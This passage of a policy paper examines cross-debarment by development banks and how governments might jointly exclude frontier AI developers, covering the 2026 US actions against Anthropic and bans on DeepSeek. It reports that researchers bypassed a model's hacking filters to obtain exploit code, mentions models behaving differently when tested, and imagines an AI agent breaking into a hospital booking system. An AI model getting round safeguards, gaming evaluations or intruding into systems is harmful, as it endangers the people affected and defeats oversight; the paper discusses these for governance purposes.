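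Debarment also hurts honest officials, because fewer bidders usually means higher prices or worse work. Søreide and colleagues cite averages of 4.6 bidders for electricity projects and 6.2 for road projects financed by aid or development loans. In most of the electricity and water auctions, only two or three firms competed. Removing one of them could leave the buyer with no real choice and make it easier for the others to fix prices.

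The Bank relies on its own investigations and does not automatically debar a firm that a national court has convicted. Søreide and colleagues' last objection is that the Bank thereby suggests to the public that national courts cannot be trusted, which makes it harder for those courts to improve. They would rather the Bank pressed governments to prosecute, helped them do it, and made some loans depend on it. They think the development banks would gain far more by agreeing on such demands than by enforcing one another's debarments.

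In the same article, the case for the Bank rests on the limits of its power. The Bank cannot prosecute anyone. Governments are its members and clients, and if it accuses them too openly, it may endanger its work on health, education and infrastructure. But it still has to protect its loans, and it can refuse to pay a dishonest supplier without anyone's permission. If it relied on courts in some countries but not others, it would offend the governments whose courts it rejected. Debarment also reassures donors. Søreide and colleagues concede that the threat of debarment, especially since cross-debarment began, has probably made many suppliers less willing to offer bribes.

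Honest officials can still be deceived, so part of the critique by Søreide and colleagues seems too strong. They argue that where officials are honest, debarment only reduces competition, because such officials would not accept a bribe. But fraud featured in 86% of the Bank's debarment cases from 2007 to 2013, compared with 14% for corruption and 9% for collusion (some cases involved more than one offence). Fraud's share is high partly because it is much easier to prove, but most of these debarments still removed firms that could have cheated an honest buyer again.

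Neither side had much evidence about results. In 2016, Søreide and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the World Bank's sanctions reduced corruption or increased competition. The nearest evidence comes from a 2003 reform of the Bank's procurement rules that did not involve debarment. The reform required wider advertising of tenders, encouraged electronic procurement and gave officials less discretion. In *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, David-Barrett and Fazekas (2020) used it to examine whether such rules reduce corruption or only move it elsewhere.

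The reform applied to projects that started after 1 November 2003, while older projects continued under the old rules. David-Barrett and Fazekas could therefore compare similar contracts awarded at the same time under different rules. Their data covered more than 100 countries over 12 years. They could not observe corruption directly, so they looked for warning signs, such as a tender with only one bidder.

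The tenders that the reform targeted showed signs of more competition. The share with a single bidder fell from 22.4% to 18.7%, and the average number of bidders rose from 4.5 to 5.0. But officials also made more use of less competitive procedures that the reform did not cover, which rose from 7.3% to 9.6% of tenders. Within those procedures, the share with a single bidder rose to 81%, from either 61% or 67% (the paper gives both figures).

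These changes nearly cancel out. If the first set of figures covers only the targeted tenders, the overall share with a single bidder fell from about 25–26% to just under 25%. A single bid is not proof of corruption, and the net result could hide improvements in the most important contracts. Still, the result suggests that buyers who want to favour a supplier will look for any remaining way to do so. A shared exclusion of an AI developer could have the same weakness if ministries that wanted to keep its model could use an emergency exception or buy it as part of another product.

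The bribery argument matters less for AI, because a developer can skip a safety test without help from a corrupt official. The competition argument may matter more, because a ministry that can no longer use one frontier developer has only a few others to choose from, and they may raise their prices or have no better a safety record. Exclusion would protect the ministry only if the replacement were safer.

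### What cross-debarment adds

No published study appears to separate the effect of cross-debarment from the effect of debarment by a single bank. Szerman studied one country's register, Cerrone and colleagues gave their participants only one buyer, and Søreide and colleagues reasoned about cross-debarment without measuring its effects.

The agreement's rules allow researchers to try to measure its effect in two ways. They could compare firms that a bank debarred shortly before the agreement took effect with those debarred shortly afterwards, since only the second group also lost the other banks' business. They could also compare debarments of just over one year with slightly shorter ones, which the other banks do not enforce. Either comparison would involve few firms. The second could also be biased, because a bank might choose a term with the one-year limit in mind, and firms with shorter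 terms may have cooperated more. Both would measure only the extra harm to debarred firms, not whether the threat of losing five banks' business had made other firms more honest.

For now, the case for cross-debarment rests mainly on the reasoning that a firm has more to lose when more buyers refuse to deal with it. Huawei's losses after TSMC stopped deliveries are consistent with that, although they came from losing supplies rather than customers. But when five banks exclude a bidder together, every country that borrows from them loses a possible supplier, including countries where the firm did nothing wrong. Their governments do not get to decide whether the loss of competition is worth it.

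## How have governments already excluded AI developers?

Governments have already shut AI developers out of markets and contracts, but so far each has acted on its own. In 2025, several governments banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices. In 2026, the United States acted twice against Anthropic, for nearly opposite reasons. The Pentagon cut the company off in February for insisting on limits to military use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of the models because it thought their safeguards were too weak.

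### The export-control letter of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before approving its release.

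Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got round Fable 5's filters (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials called Anthropic the next day, Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details in the first call and simply asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

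A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

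The Commerce Department cannot put an American company on the Entity List, so Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single exporter that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters need not go through the interagency process used for licences, and that this one had not (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that process made the letter much faster than an Entity List decision, but it also meant that no other department had to agree.

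The letter rested on two new legal claims, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was that an AI model is itself a controlled technology. The other was that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export, although the bureau had advised companies for years that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

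### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

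Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. It had, however, reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Amazon's prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

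Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a filter. They disagreed about whether the researchers had obtained anything that a hacker could not get elsewhere. Only Anthropic has published test results on that question, and they cover only the technique in Amazon's report, so they could not rule out a wider bypass that officials knew about. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why a worldwide restriction was justified.

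### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

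By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings when someone found a serious bypass.

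Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore face a form of exclusion for breaking its promises, which was never true of companies that made the Seoul commitments. However, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed and the letter does not define what would bring the controls back. The letter also gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. On 18 June, four members of the House had asked for details including the criteria for lifting the restriction and the evidence for imposing it, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). An allied government that wanted to help enforce the commitments could not tell from the public record whether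 Anthropic had broken one.

The episode provides some evidence that exclusion can change what developers do. Anthropic closed the bypass in under three weeks, even though it thought the bypass was harmless. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate. It is less clear whether the public is any safer, because the government never showed that the behaviour it stopped was dangerous.

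In September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026), while the Pentagon was still trying to keep the company out of its own contracts.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

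The Pentagon's concern was who decides what the military may do. It said that a supplier that restricted lawful uses would "insert itself into the chain of command", in a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Officials also argued that the uses that worried Anthropic were already prohibited. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the designation on the grounds that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

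Amodei replied that Anthropic did not want to take part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions applied to broad categories of use. He supported using AI for foreign intelligence and praised the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, but thought current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. He also thought mass domestic surveillance went against American values.

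If the law already forbade both uses, a contract that also forbade them would hardly have restricted the Pentagon further. But it would have given Anthropic grounds to object whenever it thought an operation violated the contract, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to do that.

*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that officials first gave Anthropic 72 hours to agree and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the limits. Amodei still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

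The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where a customer used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the law required Hegseth to choose the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers.

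On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from defence work. Only she could grant an exemption, and only for a critical national security task with "no viable alternative". The applicant also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Claude was helping to analyse intelligence in the war with Iran at the time, so an immediate ban would have disrupted operations.

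Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the new memo no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. The article also reported that contractors might find it hard to tell whether they used Claude, because other suppliers' software may rely on it. A coalition that excluded a developer could face the same difficulty in several countries at once.

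The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI makes its reasons for excluding Anthropic harder to judge. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said respected the same two principles. Lee and colleagues write that OpenAI built its protections into the technical system and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's, whereas Anthropic had sought contractual prohibitions. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's control over them. That would explain why it chose another supplier, but not why it also told every defence contractor to remove Claude, since it could have switched suppliers by ending the contract.

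Critics saw the designation as a punishment. The power was meant for cases in which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems, and the government had never before used it against an American company. A federal court in California set aside one version of the designation in August, calling the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But an appeals court upheld a parallel version in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

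### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's US download chart in late January 2025, and within about two weeks several governments had barred their staff from using it. They worried mainly about data, because DeepSeek stored users' information on servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. The governments did not accuse DeepSeek of skipping safety tests or breaking a promise about them.

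On 31 January, Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, and the cabinet announced a full ban for government bodies three days later. On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from all their systems and devices and block new installations, citing an unacceptable security risk. The minister, Tony Burke, said the decision did not depend on the company's nationality. South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers the same week.

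The United States restricted DeepSeek piecemeal. The Navy, NASA and later the Commerce Department told staff not to use it, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices, followed by New York and Virginia. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence law to require the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from its public administration in July 2025, after a warning from the country's cybersecurity agency. The agency exempted downloadable DeepSeek models that an organisation ran on its own equipment with no connection to the company's servers. This exemption fits a concern about data, but would make little sense if the model itself were unsafe.

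The timing suggests that governments paid attention to one another, but none had to follow another's decision, and they chose different scopes. The bans resemble the parallel listings that allies use in export controls, but they came much faster. They also caused little disruption, because few agencies could have come to depend on a chatbot that had only just become popular, and the public could keep using it. It would be much harder for governments to copy a ban within two weeks if the developer's models already ran inside their systems, as the Pentagon's experience with Claude shows.

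Most of the device bans set no conditions that DeepSeek could meet to have them lifted. Privacy regulators did better. On 30 January, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February at the urging of the regulator, which found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The South Korean measure came closest to the development banks' conditional release, because the regulator identified a breach and let DeepSeek return once the company had taken steps to correct it.

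### How procurement can make voluntary testing compulsory

A government can also exclude a developer without naming it, by setting contract terms that the developer does not meet. Tillipman expects this to happen with the voluntary testing arrangement in the executive order of June 2026. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, but Trump cut this to 30 days after the industry objected.

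Tillipman describes three ways the government could make participation a condition of sale. Congress could require it by law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Suppliers then found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate version for the government. The White House could also add the requirement to procurement rules, or individual agencies could add it to their own tenders. Tillipman thinks that rewarding participants with a better rating may be more powerful at first than requiring participation, because it changes suppliers' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

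The Energy Department has already used the second method for a different purpose. To carry out an executive order against "woke AI", it treats compliance with the government's "unbiased AI" principles as essential to winning a contract and getting paid, and it can terminate the contract of a supplier that does not comply. These terms bind subcontractors at every level, so a model developer may have to meet them without signing a federal contract itself. A main contractor that falsely certifies compliance can face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

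A national security memorandum issued within days of the June order comes closer to debarment. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts where the company is only a subcontractor.

Precedent supports Tillipman's prediction. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later became law. But defence contractors resisted a similar cybersecurity scheme and delayed it for years. According to Spencer Fane, the order's 1 August deadline for the testing framework passed with no framework publicly confirmed. OpenAI had already said it would give the government early access. It may have hoped for federal business, but it may also have feared being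 treated like Anthropic, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what procurement alone can achieve.

Secrecy is a larger problem for any shared scheme. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay confidential, because developers could otherwise prepare for them, but objects to classifying the standard itself. The order gives developers no enforceable right to see or challenge the assessment. Allied governments would be in much the same position if the US government asked them to refuse a model that had failed a test they could not examine.

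### The cases compared

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and the Commerce Department later penalised it for not making other limits strong enough. A developer that saw both actions might conclude that satisfying whichever officials held power was safer than keeping its published commitments. No US ally took part in either decision, although the June letter also cut off users in allied countries.

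| | Commerce Department letter | Pentagon designation | DeepSeek device bans | Procurement terms under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use | Fear that China could obtain official data | Would be a refusal to join voluntary testing |
| Speed | Hours | Days to impose; about seven months planned for removal | About two weeks for the first bans | Probably slow, contract by contract |
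| Reach | Foreign users in law, all users in practice | Pentagon and contractors' defence work; Trump separately ordered all agencies to stop | Government staff and devices, and sometimes critical infrastructure | Federal suppliers and their subcontractors |
| Allied participation | None | None | Separate national bans, with no duty to copy | None so far |
| Route back | Negotiated commitments; controls can return | Exemptions for critical tasks; otherwise a policy change or the courts | Usually none stated | Join the testing |

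## How could a shared exclusion scheme for frontier AI be built?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for governments to enforce one another's debarments of AI developers that break safety commitments. Researchers have proposed related schemes, and the development banks' agreement contains many of the rules those schemes lack. The design below is built from these precedents.

### The nearest proposals

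Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules met minimum safety standards and whether its regulator enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting AI chips there. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's regulator falls short of international standards.

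To get a certificate, a country might have to write the trade bans into its own law. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but they would then have to change their laws to avoid taking part. Trager and colleagues accept that such a strict agreement would be harder to start and might unravel if a major market left.

One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

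Certifying countries would be a clumsy way to enforce one company's promises. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, were based in a certified country, it would face no penalty until its own regulator acted. If the country lost its certificate, its careful developers would lose their markets just as Larch would.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks do. The companies would verify who rents more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government could then order the companies to refuse particular customers, possibly including firms on the Entity List.

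Rented computing gives governments finer control than chip exports, because a cloud company can reduce or cut off access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim also thought the checks could help the US government verify that companies keep their voluntary commitments. They cite a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, that the United States allow sales of its most advanced chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards, which comes closer to a penalty.

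Draft treaties on AI mostly penalise countries. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans would come before sabotage or military force, except in emergencies.

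The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, already used about four times that many. A scheme to enforce safety commitments would have a much narrower aim, since developers that kept their promises could keep building frontier models, but the scheme could still borrow the treaty's short deadlines.

Procurement rules are the most developed of these ideas. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making AI safety standards a condition of US federal contracts, as the government did with cybersecurity. The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many required controls, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon then created three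 levels of checking: self-assessment, a review of the contractor's security plan, and an on-site inspection.

Schoemaker would reserve expensive audits for the riskiest systems, because the Pentagon's programme covers about 80,000 companies. An outside assessment costs each of them roughly $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. There are so few frontier developers that governments could inspect them all on site, even at a much higher cost per inspection.

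### Which breaches could count

The development banks share definitions of four offences, but AI regulators have no equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that reporting duties differ in whether they specify who must receive the report, what triggers it, when it is due and the consequences of not reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that deadlines also differ. From January 2027, a developer that reports an incident after ten days could be on time in California and a week late in New York.

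Members would have to write their own list of offences. Investigators could prove some breaches largely from records, but would have to rely on expert opinion for others.

| Breach | Main evidence | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped evaluation | The developer's safety framework, its test logs and the outside testers' records | Whether a shorter or different test was good enough |
| False safety statement | The public statement and the internal results | Whether the company knew the statement was false, or was reckless |
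| Unreported incident | Logs and messages showing when staff found out | Whether the incident was serious enough to report |
| Obstruction | Investigators' requests, and records the developer withheld or deleted | Whether the developer had a legal right to refuse |
| Inadequate safeguards | Expert tests of the model | How much risk is acceptable |

Automatic enforcement suits the first four breaches in the table but not inadequate safeguards, because a government and a developer can accept the same facts and still disagree about the danger, as in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. If one government's decision bound all the others, they would be adopting its view of how much risk is acceptable. In such cases, members could share their evidence but decide separately, as allies do when they list companies in parallel.

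Under this division, a developer with poor safeguards and perfect records would escape automatic exclusion, while a safer competitor might be excluded for filing a report late. Developers would also have a reason to promise less. Members could limit that incentive by requiring every developer that sells to them to make a few specific promises, such as an outside test before each major release. Larch could not then avoid a penalty by deleting the promise from its framework.

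### Adapting the other conditions

The banks enforce only published debarments. Governments could keep this rule and publish the developer's name, the breach, a summary of the evidence and the length of the debarment. They would have to withhold some details, such as prompts that get past a model's filters, and share them confidentially with other members.

Multilateral development banks enforce each other's debarments only if they last more than a year. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so six months might be a better minimum for AI. Governments should not use this lower minimum to impose many short debarments, which worked badly in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. A warning or fine would suit minor breaches better.

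The banks' agreement covers only decisions made after it took effect. Governments could limit their scheme further, to breaches committed after it takes effect, since companies made many of their earlier promises when breaking them carried no penalty. Investigators would judge each breach by the version of the framework in force at the time.

Banks also have ten years from the misconduct to reach a decision, but a developer may retire a model and delete its logs long before that. Three years would be more realistic if developers had to keep their test records that long. If a developer concealed a breach, the period could start when a regulator discovered it.

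A bank must make its own finding rather than adopt one from a court or another institution. This condition would be especially valuable for AI because it would stop political decisions from spreading. Members would not have to follow the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic or the US listing of Z.ai, since neither was based on a finding that the company had broken a safety commitment. A member also could not debar a developer only because the developer had failed another government's classified test.

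The bank that imposes a debarment also decides when it ends. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to satisfy only the government that debarred it, but that government might demand concessions unrelated to safety. The original decision should therefore set the conditions for lifting the debarment. If an independent reviewer confirmed that the developer had met them, the other members could stop enforcing the debarment even if that government refused to lift it.

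Members would need to be able to opt out of enforcing an exclusion, as the development banks can, but they should have to publish a reason and a date for reconsidering. Unlike the World Bank, a government that wants to keep using a model has no confidential confessions to protect.

In 2010 the World Bank planned to state in its bidding documents that a firm accepts the possibility of cross-debarment when it submits a bid. Governments could put the same clause in AI contracts and require developers to declare that they follow their published safety frameworks. That declaration would turn a voluntary promise into a statement the buyer had relied on.

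The scheme could start with two governments, since the banks' agreement needed only two members to meet its requirements before it took effect. To choose other members, the founders could use some of the criteria for rating countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), such as whether they have joined AI investigations with other countries or ruled on foreign AI providers since 2024.

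### Who would establish the facts?

A national regulator, or the AI Office in the EU, may already have the legal powers to investigate. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave contact with developers to national regulators because governments will be reluctant to let an international body see their companies' secrets. But a developer's home regulator may also be under the most pressure to protect it. A scheme should therefore let any member investigate developers that sell in its territory.

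AI safety and security institutes have more of the relevant technical skill. Ten of them, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed an international network in November 2024, and some have tested models together. Most need developers' consent to access models and cannot punish developers. If the institutes' test results could lead directly to debarment, developers might show them less, and governments would lose early warning of dangerous abilities.

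A new international body could apply one standard to everyone. Governments would probably resist giving it control over their AI companies, just as the development banks rejected a joint tribunal. But setting up a new body doesn't have to take years. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944.

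The most practical arrangement would probably be for the national regulator to investigate and decide, while institutes from two other member countries advise on technical disputes without taking part in the decision. Independent auditors could do some of the checking. Schoemaker recommends this use of auditors for US procurement, but would leave final approval to the government.

Regulators also need to prevent developers from influencing the tests, because a company that can watch an evaluation could change how its model behaves while being tested. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported a proposed EU rule under which the Commission could require developers to switch off logging that would let them track its tests.

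### A ladder of measures

The penalties should become harsher only if the developer fails to correct the breach. Members could use five steps:

1. The regulator that found the breach issues a public warning, with conditions and a deadline.
2. Its government suspends new contracts with the developer while the regulator decides the case.
3. If the regulator confirms the breach, all the members debar the developer from new public contracts, unless they opt out.
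4. Members with authority over chipmakers or cloud companies stop them from giving the developer more computing for training.
5. Members close their markets to the developer's models.

Only the third step would be automatic. Each government would decide separately on the last two, which some members lack the power to take.

A limit on computing must leave the developer enough to run the missing tests, repair the model and serve existing customers. Egan and Heim's customer checks would help, because a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and can restore access once the developer complies. The limit would work more slowly against companies with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, because governments could stop them from buying more chips but could not easily stop them from using the ones they have.

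If a model poses an immediate danger, a government should be able to act without first going through the lesser sanctions. The Future of Life Institute supports giving the Commission the power to order temporary measures in such cases. An emergency order should apply to the dangerous model and end once the developer has made it safe, even if the developer is still debarred for breaking its commitment.

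The conditions for ending a debarment would depend on what the developer had done wrong. If it had skipped a test, it would have to complete the test, publish a correction and show an independent reviewer that it had followed its framework for the next model. A minimum term would stop a developer from breaking a promise, gaining from launching the model early and then escaping the penalty by complying at once.

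### Larch from incident to release

Suppose eight of the ten governments that buy from Larch have joined the scheme. On 1 March Larch releases a model and announces that an outside laboratory has tested the model's hacking abilities, although the laboratory has not started. On 10 April an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's booking system. Larch's engineers record the break-in that day, but the company does not report it within the scheme's 15-day limit.

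The hospital complains on 20 May to the regulator in its own country, which is a member. The regulator obtains Larch's internal messages and its contract with the laboratory. On 1 July it warns Larch publicly and gives it 30 days to report the incident, correct its announcement and let the laboratory do the test. Larch reports the incident but refuses the outside test, arguing that its own staff had tested the model thoroughly. AI institutes in two other member countries examine the staff's results and conclude that the tests left out most of what the laboratory was supposed to check.

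After hearing Larch's defence, the regulator decides on 15 September that the company skipped an evaluation, made a false safety statement and failed to report an incident on time. It does not have to decide whether the model's safeguards were adequate. It debars Larch for at least nine months from 1 October and notifies the other seven members, which check the decision against the scheme's conditions without re-examining the facts.

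Six of the countries enforce the debarment. The seventh opts out because its tax office depends on Larch's model and cannot replace it before spring. The country publishes that reason and promises to reconsider in April. In the other countries, agencies have up to six months to phase out their existing contracts.

Larch then moves the model into a spin-off that it still controls. The debarment covers the spin-off too, because the scheme uses the development banks' criteria for control. In January, with the test still not done, two members forbid cloud companies under their authority to rent Larch more computing for training.

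The following month, Larch gives in. The laboratory finds two weaknesses, Larch fixes them, and the two governments lift the computing limit. The debarment continues until 1 July, when its minimum term ends. By then an independent reviewer has confirmed that Larch had its next model tested before release. The regulator lifts the debarment, and the other members do the same.

Nearly six months pass between the break-in and the debarment, and the model stays on sale throughout. Even a scheme that works as planned may therefore be too slow to protect the public from a particular model. It would mainly affect how Larch and its competitors behave before their next releases.

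### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules treat a government's own purchases separately from sales to everyone else. For purchases, the main treaty is the Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds the EU, Japan and many other rich economies, but not China. It covers only the public bodies and contract sizes that each member has listed. Article VIII lets a government exclude a supplier, where there is supporting evidence, on grounds such as:

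- false declarations;
- significant or persistent failures under earlier contracts;
- final judgments for serious crimes or other serious offences;
- professional misconduct, or conduct that reflects badly on the supplier's commercial integrity.

The contract clauses described above would help governments meet these tests. If Larch declared in a bid that it followed its safety framework, skipping a test the framework required could make the declaration false. If its contract required it to report incidents, not reporting one would be a failure of performance, although a single missed report might not be significant enough. Inadequate safeguards fit the list less well unless the contract set a specific standard. Another government's decision might not count as enough supporting evidence, so members should exchange the evidence as well as the decision.

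The procurement agreement has its own security exception, which covers purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A defence ministry could probably use it to exclude a developer, but a tax office would find that harder.

Closing a market or restricting chip exports raises different questions about WTO rules on goods and services. Trager and colleagues think these rules would permit trade limits based on AI safety, although they note that lawyers disagree about how far the rules cover AI. A government can restrict trade to protect life or health if the measure is necessary and does not discriminate unfairly. To judge necessity, WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

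The ladder would help a government pass this test, since the government could show that it had tried a warning and a debarment before closing its market. The government would also have to treat its own developers the same way. If a coalition excluded a Chinese company for filing an incident report late but only warned an American company for the same thing, China would have a strong complaint.

Trager and colleagues are optimistic partly because they assume the restrictions would follow internationally agreed standards. A few governments enforcing standards they had written themselves would have a weaker case.

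Governments may also take action they consider necessary for their "essential security interests". The treaty on goods limits this exception to particular situations, including trade in arms and an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed. A government might be able to use the exception to justify withholding chips from a developer that was helping a hostile army, but it would probably not be able to do so if the developer had only filed a report late.

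### Why companies should not organise the exclusion

Competition law is a greater risk if developers or their suppliers agree to shut out a competitor. US courts have treated some boycotts of this kind as illegal whatever their purpose. A safety motive may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

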